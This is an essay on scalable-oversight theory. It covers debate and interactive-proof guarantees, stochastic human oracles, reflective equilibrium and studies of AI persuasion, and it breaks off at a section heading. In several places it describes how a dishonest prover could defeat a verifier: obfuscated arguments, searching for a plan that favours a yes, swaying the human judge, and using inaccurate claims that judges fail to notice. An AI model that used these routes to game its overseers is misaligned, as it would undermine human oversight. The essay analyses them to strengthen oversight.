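# Oversight questions without definite answers: what prover–verifier guarantees assume and what remains of them

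## What does a formal oversight protocol assume about the question it is asked?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI work that they could not evaluate unaided. Developers train language models partly on human feedback, in which a person judges whether an output is good or which of two is better. This method stops working when the person cannot tell. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting a law or a contract. Misplaced commas there have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a lawyer would have to read every line carefully to produce the label for a single training example. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and marks which laws the company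 has broken. An expert with enough time could check either piece of work, but nobody could afford to have this done thousands of times.

Some oversight researchers look for protocols with mathematical guarantees, using tools from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory and outside help they require. The guarantees assume that the question has a correct answer and that this answer is yes or no. These assumptions are easy to miss because they are built into the notation.

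### Provers, verifiers and a conference schedule

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak verifier. The verifier asks the prover questions, usually chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. In oversight, the prover is the AI model, and the verifier is a person or a simple program that can occasionally consult a person.

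In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use the example of a model that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. This means that, according to the records, every speaker and room is available at the scheduled times, and that none is booked for two sessions at once. We can write the schedule and the records together as one string of characters, x. L is the set of all such strings in which the schedule has no conflicts. Computer scientists call any set of strings a formal language. The question "is this schedule free of conflicts?" then becomes "is x a member of L?"

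An interactive proof for L comes with two guarantees. Completeness means that if x is in L, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept with high probability. Soundness means that if x is not in L, no prover can get the verifier to accept except with small probability.

Suppose the claim that the schedule has no conflicts breaks down into J separate requirements, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel do not overlap. The organiser, as verifier, picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. If the schedule has no conflict, an honest model can always supply the right entries and pass the check. If there is a conflict, at least one requirement fails, and the organiser picks a failing one with probability at least 1/J. The model cannot change the recorded times, so it then fails the check. A false claim therefore passes one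 check with probability at most 1 − 1/J, and n independent checks with probability at most (1 − 1/J)ⁿ.

With 100 requirements, it takes 299 random checks to push that figure below 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues also find that more than 300 are needed when the organiser gets one check in ten wrong. The organiser could have settled the claim with less work by checking each of the 100 requirements once. Random checking takes so many draws because a single bad entry makes the whole claim false, and a draw seldom lands on it.

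### A second prover

Debate avoids this by adding an opponent. In the version proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI models see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them wins. The game is zero-sum. In the schedule example, model A claims that there are no conflicts, and model B replies that Lee is due in two rooms at 10:15. The organiser compares those two entries and decides who wins. The organiser makes one check instead of three hundred because training rewards B for finding the conflict.

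Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. Their theorem is about an idealised version of the game, in which an efficient algorithm H replaces the human judge. H reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false.

A judge working alone can settle only problems that H can solve directly. With one model to propose solutions, the judge can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, the class NP. With two models taking turns, the judge can settle statements of the form "there is a move for Alice such that for every reply by Bob there is a move for Alice...". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with memory that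 grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number N and how many of them are below N/2, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. When N is 2ⁿ, about n rounds narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge needs only a few additions and one primality test, and Alice can always win if her original total was true.

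### The human as a black box

In theory, a single prover should do just as well. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a verifier talking to one untrusted prover can settle every problem in PSPACE. The proof translates the problem into algebra by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). This turns a logical formula into a polynomial, which the verifier can evaluate at numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim about one of them fails at almost any point the verifier picks at random. The organiser with 100 requirements had no such way to make a single error show up almost everywhere.

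The translation needs a formula, and human judgement does not supply one. One can ask a lawyer whether a clause is ambiguous, but one cannot write the lawyer's judgement as a formula and evaluate it at the number 17. Theorists represent such a judgement by an oracle, a function O that takes a string as a query and returns 0 or 1 in a single step, with its workings hidden. The oracle does not have to be a person. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the examples of a physician's opinion on medical records and a laboratory test on a candidate drug.

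A theorem relativises if it stays true when all the parties can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved that the two classes differ for almost all oracles, and that a single prover then cannot even establish every claim of the form "there is no counterexample". Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the intuition behind a related impossibility proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If a computation consults a random oracle many times and its output depends on every answer, the verifier has to recheck every call. This generalises the conference schedule example. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have concluded that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety.

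Debate relativises with almost no extra work. Its proof only requires that the judge can carry out the last step, so if that step includes a question to a person, the judge asks the person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this into a protocol with explicit bounds on time and human judgements. Model A writes out the whole computation, including its predictions of what a human would answer wherever the computation calls for a human judgement. Model B points to one step it claims is wrong, and the verifier checks that step with at most one query to the human. For a computation of T steps with queries of length l, an honest model needs time on the order of T log T, the verifier needs l log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The protocol relies on cross-examination, in which the parties can question separate copies of a model that have not seen the other questions.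 Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat an oracle whose answers are random draws.

As Chen and colleagues state, the guarantee assumes that the two models acting as provers have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is arguing for the truth. Several papers from 2026 try to avoid this assumption. Chen and colleagues show that one prover suffices if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Spot checks then work because the prover would have to give many false answers to produce a false output. Guan and colleagues reduce the work of checking by letting the verifier rewind the model to an earlier state and ask it something else. In their test on computations with up to 67 million oracle calls, the verifier made about 76 calls. Chiesa and colleagues also drop the robustness requirement by having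 the oracle digitally sign each answer, so that the prover cannot forge one.

Depending on the protocol, the guarantee relies on an honest opponent, a computation that tolerates errors, control over the model's memory, or a signing key, but all of these protocols check the same kind of claim. The prover claims that a computation C, run on input x with an oracle O shared by all parties, outputs a. No advance in this line of work has changed the kind of question a protocol can take.

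### What "x is in L or it is not" takes for granted

That phrase contains four assumptions about the question. The question has an answer, because a set either contains a string or does not. The answer is unique, is the same for every judge, and is either yes or no.

The last of these assumptions often limits a protocol the least, though it looks the most restrictive. A question with one long answer can be split into yes-or-no questions about its parts, such as whether the third digit is a 7. Guan and colleagues allow any number of output bits, one for each law the company may have broken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to standard methods that extend their results from yes-or-no questions to search problems, where the task is to find a solution.

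The assumption about judges is less visible, because the notation has a single O and no label for whose judgement it represents. If Ann and Ben would answer some of the queries differently, there are two oracles, and the same instructions define two languages, so x may belong to one and not the other. A theorem that relativises holds for any oracle, so it holds for both Ann's and Ben's and gives no basis for choosing between them.

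Irving and colleagues' original game can run without all four assumptions. A person can declare a winner in a debate about anything, and the sample instruction for the judge is only to pick the agent who said "the most useful true thing". The theorem adds the assumptions when it replaces the person with H.

### The gap between one third and two thirds

Computations that involve chance need a looser definition of a correct answer. Let M be a procedure that may flip coins and consult the oracle, and let p(x) be the probability that it outputs yes on input x. By the usual definition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopt, M decides the language L if p(x) is above 2/3 for every x in L and below 1/3 for every x outside it.

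The particular numbers hardly matter, because repetition reduces the error. Running M 101 times on the same input and taking the majority answer lowers the chance of a wrong result from one in three to below 0.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues require a much smaller margin. Their protocol counts as an interactive proof if the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim exceeds the permitted chance of accepting a false one by at least the inverse of a polynomial in the input size, since repetition can widen that gap.

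There has to be some gap, though, and inputs can fall into it. For example, a procedure might stop one passer-by at random and ask whether a notice on a door is polite. Suppose nine people in ten say yes to "Please shut the door", one in ten to "Shut the damn door", and half to "Shut the door". The first notice is a yes-instance, the second is a no-instance, and the third is neither. Because of the third, the procedure does not, strictly speaking, decide any language.

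The standard remedy is to leave the third notice out. A promise problem consists of two non-overlapping sets of inputs, the yes-instances and the no-instances, and a promise that the input belongs to one of them. Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984) introduced the notion in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, describing it as "a formulation of a partial decision problem". Goldreich's *On Promise Problems (a survey in memory of Shimon Even)* includes among its later uses the "gap problems" that theorists use to capture approximation tasks. An algorithm may output anything or run forever on an input that breaks the promise and still solve the problem correctly.

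Completeness and soundness therefore guarantee nothing about oversight questions that fall in the gap. A debate about "Shut the door" could end either way without contradicting any theorem, but it would still end with a verdict, and that verdict would look like the verdicts on the other two notices.

Moving the threshold to one half would give nearly every input an official answer, but distinguishing a p(x) of 0.501 from one of 0.499 would take on the order of a million runs, and closer cases would take more. It is also hard to see why a notice should count as polite if 501 passers-by in a thousand call it polite, but rude if only 499 do.

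### Questions that break an assumption

Many of the things people ask AI systems fail at least one of the four assumptions.

The assumption that a question has the same answer for every judge fails when the question is value-laden. For example, two people may each have a firm answer to whether it is wrong for a father to read his teenage daughter's diary. They can agree on every fact about the family and still disagree, because one gives more weight to privacy and the other to safety.

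Other questions are open-ended and have many good answers, so they have no unique answer. Irving and colleagues use one of these, "Where should I go on vacation?", to explain debate. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. Irving and colleagues argue that debate finds the best destination, assuming the judge can rank any two destinations. Alice then has to open with the best one, because otherwise Bob names a better one and wins. The ranking therefore gives the question a unique answer, but they recognize that such a ranking may not exist. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and they want the judge to reward her if she succeeds. To defeat her, Bob must show an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

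A question is underdetermined when the relevant facts and rules do not settle its answer. For example, a lease that forbids pets may not settle whether a tenant can keep a tank of snails. If the lease does not define "pet", the landlord and tenant never discussed it, and ordinary usage is inconsistent, there may be no correct answer, and the assumption that one exists fails. A court could rule on the snails, but its ruling might add something new to the lease. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with a legal contract, which is likely to contain passages of this sort. They acknowledge that interpreting contract language may, in the worst case, require an actual judge in a court.

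The last kind is probabilistic. If someone asks on Wednesday whether it will rain on Saturday's wedding, the right answer is something like "30 percent", because both "yes" and "no" assert more than anyone knows. We could turn this into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the chance of rain is above 25 percent, but then something has to make it true or false that the chance is above 25 percent, and whether it rains on Saturday does not do so by itself.

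The kinds overlap. Whether a contract is fair may depend on the reader's values and also on a word that nobody defined.

Lacking a definite answer is different from being hard. Nobody knows exactly how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰, but the number exists, it is the same for everyone, and a debate could in principle establish it. The theory is meant for such questions. Even the best-known failure of debate, the obfuscated argument, occurs on questions with answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) describes how a dishonest model can split a problem into many subproblems so that both models know at least one of the answers is wrong but neither knows which. To model this, the paper lets an oracle reply "I don't know the answer" as well as yes or no. That reply fits the question about primes but not the one about snails, because someone who had read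 the lease and knew everything about how people use the word "pet" could still be right to say that the matter is open.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether more time, a faster computer or a better expert would help answer the question. These would help with the prime count but may not help with the snails or the diary. Disagreement among experts is a poor guide, since mathematicians can argue for years over whether a long proof is correct, even though that question has a definite answer.

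Most papers in this literature only imply, through their notation, that they are restricted to questions with answers. Zhang and colleagues state the restriction explicitly. Their model begins with a set S of natural-language statements and a map that assigns true or false to each one, and they add that "statements without a definite truth value are outside the model". They exclude tasks such as preference elicitation, creative work and contested judgements. They think dialogue with a model may still be useful for these tasks, but their guarantees do not apply. Whoever uses the protocol must therefore decide before the review starts whether the statement belongs in S, and the theorems do not help with that decision.

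Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a language L whose problems have yes-or-no answers that may depend on human judgement, so the person who answers the queries also helps determine which strings belong to L.

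## Can human judgement serve as the definition of the right answer?

One way to give such questions a definite answer is to define it by human judgements. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, "correct" means whatever the judging procedure M would output if someone collected every human judgement it calls for. Nobody has to collect them all, as long as each would come out one way or the other if someone asked for it.

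### A contract with 400 clauses

For the legal contract that motivates their work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that "correctness is defined by human judgement". They do not write out a procedure, but one might work as follows. Suppose a model drafts a contract of 400 clauses. Under M, the overseer asks a lawyer whether each clause is clear, whether it reflects the client's instructions, and whether any two clauses conflict. M outputs yes if the lawyer finds no fault. The lawyer would have to answer 800 questions about single clauses and 79,800 about pairs, which at one minute per question would take about 34 working weeks.

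In a debate, the lawyer answers only one of these 80,600 questions, the one where the opponent disputes the drafting model's prediction. The theorem guarantees that an honest model can still get the result that the lawyer would have produced by spending the 34 weeks answering all of them.

The definition also works for questions that had no answer before. Suppose clause 212 forbids pets and nothing settles whether snails are pets. If M asks "Does this clause forbid a tank of snails?", the lawyer has to say yes or no, and her answer is correct for this M and this lawyer. If M asks whether the clause is clear, she will probably say no and the contract will fail, which is more useful to the client. Both questions now have definite answers, but the lawyer learned nothing about the contract by answering the one about snails.

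The guarantee therefore covers only agreement with M. A court may later read clause 212 differently, and the client may lose a lawsuit, without contradicting the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues seem to want a stronger guarantee, because they list as an open problem what happens when O answers some queries incorrectly. If O defines correctness, its answers can't be incorrect. The problem makes sense only if we measure the lawyer's answers against another standard, such as the judgement of a more careful lawyer or the court.

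Someone also has to choose M. In another of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to include only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. A colleague might accept four weeks, or count weekly quizzes. Both plans are reasonable and each defines a correct answer, but the answers may differ. In a variant, the model proposes the plan, and M checks that every step is justified before carrying it out. The question then counts as a yes-instance if at least one acceptable plan leads to yes. A model rewarded in training for a yes can search the acceptable plans for one that leads to yes. Its opponent then has no error to point out, even if most other acceptable plans lead to no.

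The wording of the questions is also part of M. Two phrasings of the same question are different queries to the oracle, and the formalism doesn't require them to get the same answer. For example, "Is this clause clear?" and "Could a hostile lawyer find a second meaning in this clause?" may well get different answers.

### What a person would say after unlimited reflection

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, consider a better standard of correctness than the judgement of a tired or biased lawyer. Under this standard, the right answer is the one a person would give if someone pointed out their biases in a way that helped the person avoid them, and if they had access to all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as they liked.

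Philosophers call this end state reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. A person starts with judgements made in good conditions, looks for principles that account for them, and revises the judgements or the principles until they agree. In the version most philosophers prefer, the person also considers every plausible principle and every relevant argument for it, which nobody can do.

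Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their result as covering any problem whose solutions people could verify by "extremely extensive human reflection". Their theorem covers such reflection only in the sense of a procedure that combines a huge number of ordinary judgements, like the 80,600 about the contract. It does not turn any of those judgements into the one the lawyer would make after unlimited thought.

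Debate might help with that. Irving and Askell return to the vacation example and follow a different line of argument from the one about passports. Alice, who proposed Alaska, says that Bali is far too hot. Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, and Bob points out that it is January. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument. But if both debaters can predict which lines they would win, Alice has already chosen her best one, so her defeat is evidence that Bali would win the others too. Bali is then correct in the sense that no further argument would change the verdict.

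This works if the judge has settled preferences and the arguments only add information. In a 2018 talk, Askell gave the example of a buyer choosing between two bicycles who cares so much about riding up the local hills that nothing true about the other bicycle, even a price $100 lower, could change the decision. Many holidaymakers have no such settled preference between heat and cold. If the judge is one of them and Bob says "you prefer too hot to too cold", the judge may come to believe it, and so make it true.

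Irving and Askell think it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for actual humans. They quote Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational entity inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If no such entity exists, removing a person's errors won't necessarily reveal an answer. They also expect debate to correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and reinforce the biases of those below it. They call this threshold an intuition and say that nobody knows whether people are above it.

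They also say that correctness may vary between communities. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. One could find out by asking earlier players how much the trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. So even if the judge is perfectly reflective, we still need to specify who the judge is and exactly what M asks.

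### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose Ruth has no view on whether a father may read his teenage daughter's diary. He is worried because she has skipped lunch several times. The argument against reading it is that a diary is a place to think without an audience, and a parent who reads it takes that away. The argument for reading it is that parents are responsible for their children's health and may look where they otherwise shouldn't.

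If Ruth hears the privacy argument first, she adopts the principle that parents should leave diaries alone except in an emergency. She then takes the safety argument to be about emergencies, and a few missed lunches are not an emergency, so she concludes that the father was wrong. If she hears the safety argument first, she adopts the principle that parents may look when they have a real worry. The privacy argument then persuades her that he should rarely look and should admit it afterwards, but he did have a real worry, so she concludes that he was not wrong. In both cases she has heard both arguments, and her judgement agrees with her principle.

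Suppose we score Ruth's view as 0 if she is undecided, negative if she thinks the father was wrong, and positive if she thinks he was justified. Each argument moves her by one unit, but by only half a unit if she already leans the other way. Hearing about privacy first takes her to −1, and safety then brings her back to −0.5. The reverse order leaves her at +0.5. Going over both arguments again, in either order, widens the gap, taking her from −0.5 to −1 or from +0.5 to +1. The order matters here because the weight of an argument depends on what she thinks when she hears it. If the arguments always kept their full weight, both orders would leave her at 0.

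M could fix the order of the arguments, but that would make the answer definite by an arbitrary choice. It could instead require the same verdict in both orders and otherwise report that there is no definite answer. But Ruth can hear an argument for the first time only once, so another judge would have to hear the other order, and if their verdicts differ, the cause may be a difference between the judges rather than the order.

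Real people show such effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which order and framing influenced professional philosophers' moral judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the influence. Rawls accepted that one person may have more than one equilibrium and that "the course of reflection itself" may affect where they end up. Defenders of the method reply that a person who reflects widely enough will learn about order effects and can correct for them. Ruth could do that, but the obvious correction would return her to 0, where she has no verdict.

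Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten reasoners searching for reflective equilibrium. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN, and a principle accepts all cases that are close enough to a central one. When an intuition about a case clashes with the principle, the reasoner can drop the intuition, change the central case, change how close a case must be to it, or postpone the case. The rules guarantee that every reasoner reaches an equilibrium. When the ten began with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Even reasoners with the same principle and the same intuitions often reached different equilibria, and seeing the cases in different orders increased the divergence.

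The simulation may exaggerate the importance of order, because its reasoners never reopen a case once they have classified it. They also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would bring their views closer together. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a different model, in which each reasoner can see all the relevant sentences from the start. In that model, adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve the commitments. This is compatible with the simulation's result, since Ruth's view might be better thought out after either order and still depend on the order.

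### Is there anything for the judgement to get right?

How much this matters depends on whether the diary question has an answer that Ruth could miss. Moral realists think it does. *The despair of normative realism bot*, by Joe Carlsmith, describes a strong version of this view, in which there are moral facts beyond anything in the scientific picture of the world. One reason to believe something like this is that people whose views are consistent and settled can still seem plainly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone whose considered judgement is that killing at random is morally required. Such a person might bring all their principles into line with that judgement, and if the resulting equilibrium defined the right answer, they would be right.

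Realists can still use reflective equilibrium as evidence, just as careful scientific procedure provides evidence of what is true without defining it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the method an account of justification, not truth. If realism is right, the debate theorem remains true, but an overseer also needs a reason to think that M's output matches the moral facts, and nobody knows how to test whether it does. Irving and Askell set this objective sense of "good" aside because it is "not yet available as a target for AI training".

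Ideal-observer views make the right answer depend on an idealised person. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. This had been something like his best guess, but he finds it circular, because deciding which changes to a person count as improvements seems to require the values the view was supposed to settle. He also finds it indeterminate, because different improvements may produce idealised selves who disagree, and too passive, because a person who waits to discover what such a self would say may be avoiding a choice that is theirs to make.

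Debate faces a further difficulty here because nobody can question the idealised lawyer. Model A can predict what she would say, but if model B disputes the prediction, the verifier has to ask the actual lawyer. The guarantee therefore holds for the actual lawyer's answers, and extends to the idealised lawyer's only if the two would agree or if M tolerates the differences.

The case that nothing beyond judgement determines the right answer is strongest for choosing a vacation. If people know everything about Alaska and Bali and still prefer Bali, it is hard to see what could make Alaska the right answer for them. Some philosophers extend this to morality and regard moral answers as the product of suitable reasoning. Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. On this view, Ruth can reach different verdicts in different orders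 without having made a mistake in either.

This position suits the guarantee best, because once we fix M and O, there is nothing further for a debate to get wrong. But it also makes it hard to object when a debater changes the judge's mind. If the judge's opinion at the end defines the right answer, a model can make its claim true by persuading the judge of it. To rule this out, M has to specify both whose judgement counts and when.

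### Before or after the argument

In the formal model O is a fixed function that nothing the provers say can alter, whereas people's judgements can change as they talk with a persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Compared with that group, 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the first two experiments combined, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a statement supported it after talking to an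 AI.

Groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and the number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation. Participants were bad at noticing inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the message length and typing speed of the debaters, its advantage over them disappeared.

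Most of the change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

The effect of persuasion also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard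 deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users to sit through open persuasion. An overseer who judges debates has to sit through it. But neither study tested a debate. Each participant heard from only one persuader, and an opponent who answered the claims might cancel much of the effect. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. In that study, AI systems argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The systems could shift belief substantially in either direction, but later corrections reversed the effect of the false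 arguments.

With a conspiracy theory, we can use the facts to decide which judgement was better. With a policy or a diary, we have a judgement from before the argument, one from just after it, and perhaps one from ten months later. We have to decide which of them O represents. The first was made without pressure, but possibly also without relevant facts. For example, nobody would want to hold a traveller to choosing Bali if they chose it before learning that their passport wouldn't arrive in time. The second is better informed, but may also reflect the pressure of 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. After ten months most of the effect has gone, and we cannot tell from the ratings whether people recovered from pressure or forgot good reasons.

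*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. It seems sensible to count judgements changed by persuasion and discount those changed by manipulation. But judges who cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones cannot apply this test without help, so M would have to include fact-checking and perhaps a limit on how much a debater may say.

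The choice also affects completeness. Suppose the overseer lets the opponent explain its objection instead of only naming the step it disputes. The honest model has predicted that the lawyer will call clause 212 clear, as she would after reading it carefully on her own. The opponent produces a page of far-fetched alternative readings, she reads it and says the clause is unclear, and the honest model loses. The overseer could prevent this by asking a lawyer who has not seen the page. But if one of those readings is plausible, that lawyer may miss it, and the opponent is there to point out such readings.

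## What is guaranteed when the human is modelled as a random source of answers?

So far, each query to the oracle has had one fixed answer. But if an overseer asked a hundred lawyers whether clause 212 is clear, perhaps 80 would say yes and 20 would say no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (ICML 2024) extend debate to this case by making the oracle stochastic. Each query has a fixed probability of getting a yes, and each reply is an independent draw with that probability, even when the same question is repeated.

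The theorem holds whatever the randomness represents. One interpretation is that each query goes to a person picked at random. Developers who train language models on human feedback make a similar assumption when they treat a rater's choice between two outputs as a sample from a distribution.

The output of the judging procedure M is now random even if M itself is deterministic. In the debate, model A claims that p(x), the probability that M outputs yes on input x, is at least 2/3, and model B disputes this.

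### How small errors add up

When answers are fixed, A writes down its predictions of them and B points to a wrong one. This no longer works when answers are random. If 80 in 100 lawyers would call the clause clear, a record in which one lawyer calls it unclear is not wrong. A can be wrong only about the probability. The verifier can only estimate that probability by sampling, so the protocol has to allow small errors.

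Small errors in the reply probabilities can add up and change the result. Suppose M asks 1,000 people a question to which all of them would say no, and outputs yes if the number of yes answers is odd. Then p(x) is 0. If each person's probability of saying yes is off by 0.001, p(x) rises to 0.43. An error of δ in the probability of one reply can change p(x) by at most δ, so errors of δ in T steps can change it by up to Tδ. Errors of about 1/T per step can therefore reverse the verdict.

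Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such procedures with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change with its input. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|P[M says yes with O] − P[M says yes with O′]| < K · max |P[O(z) = yes] − P[O′(z) = yes]|,

where the maximum runs over all queries z. In words, if no query's probability changes by more than δ, then p(x) changes by less than Kδ. Every procedure of T steps meets the condition for some K of order T. The odd-number rule is about this bad, with a K of 1,000. If M instead picks one of the 1,000 replies at random and outputs it, p(x) is the average of the probabilities, and K is 1 however many people there are.

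Brown-Cohen and colleagues use nearly the same pair of examples to argue that the condition excludes little of value. If an error about one person can flip the result, they write, "it is almost not meaningful to ask for the statistic". This is convincing for the odd-number rule, which nobody would use to make a decision, but some sensible instructions are just as sensitive. The contract procedure described earlier asks 80,600 questions and passes the contract only if no answer reveals a fault. A contract in which no lawyer would find a fault is certain to pass, but if each answer has a 1 in 80,600 chance of wrongly reporting one, the contract fails 63 percent of the time. K is 80,600 here, although "reject the contract if anything is wrong with it" is a natural instruction.

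The overseer can repair this by rewriting M. Suppose M puts each question to 101 lawyers and takes the majority answer, and that on any given question 99 percent of lawyers would find no fault. K then falls to about 3, but the procedure needs 8.1 million answers instead of 80,600. Debate can make this practical if it needs only a small part of those answers.

### One run of the protocol

The protocol first sets the precision d to 150K, rounded up. The two models then work through M one step at a time, and each step writes one bit.

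1. A states a probability p̂ that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends. For a mechanical step, such as adding two numbers, this is 0 or 1. For a human judgement, it is the share of people who would say yes.
2. The models flip a shared coin. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the numbers and drop the whole part. For example, 0.83 and 0.41 give 0.24. The bit is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
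3. B can stop the run if it believes that p̂ is wrong. If it does not, the models move on to the next step.
4. If B stops the run, the verifier collects r = 192·d²·log 100 human answers to that one question, where log is the natural logarithm. A loses if the share of yes answers differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise.
5. If B never stops the run, the last bit is the verdict.

The coin is fair as long as one of the two numbers is random, so neither model can bias it alone. Cross-examination provides the secrecy this requires. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) presents the protocol as a short program that calls the verifier, and so needs human answers, only when B rejects one of A's probabilities.

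If A states every probability correctly, the debate is a fair run of M and ends in yes with probability p(x). If B stops such a run because it favours A, the verifier finds A's number accurate at least 49 times in 50, in which case B loses. If A misstates a probability by a wide margin, B stops the run and the verifier confirms the error. A run with errors too small for the verifier to detect reliably is a fair run of M with a slightly different oracle, and the Lipschitz condition limits A's gain from them to K/d, which is at most 1/150.

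### The theorem and the caffeine review

Theorem 6.2 of the paper covers any language L that a K-Lipschitz procedure M decides in T steps, with queries of length l. An honest model needs time of order K²T log T, the verifier needs time of order K² + l log T, and the number of human answers is of order K². If the correct answer is yes, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 whatever B does. If the correct answer is no and B is honest, A wins with probability at most 2/5. Both bounds hold even if the dishonest model has unlimited computing power.

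Irving told a mathematician who asked about the 3/5 guarantee that all that matters is that it exceeds one half. Taking the majority verdict of 71 independent debates reduces the chance of error to less than 5 percent.

In slides for the conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise the result as needing only a constant number of human judgements. This is true if K stays constant as the procedure gets longer. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, then K² grows as fast as T, and the bound no longer guarantees any saving over carrying out M in full.

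Their worked example is the review of studies on caffeine and learning. The researcher's plan, M, includes an instruction to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, which calls for human judgement. Suppose A leaves out a study and states that 3/4 of raters would say it has such a flaw. B objects, so the verifier asks raters. A wins if the share who see such a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise B wins.

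The protocol rewards A for correctly reporting what share of raters see the flaw. The raters do not vote on whether to exclude the study. If A had said 95 percent and 75 percent of raters saw the flaw, A would lose, even though most raters agree with A that the study is flawed. The shared coin then decides whether the study is excluded, so in about a quarter of honest runs it stays in the review even though most people think it is flawed.

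The tolerance for "close enough" is also narrow. With K = 1, it is 1/(4d) = 1/600, so A wins only if the share of raters lies between 74.83 and 75.17 percent.

### Twenty million answers

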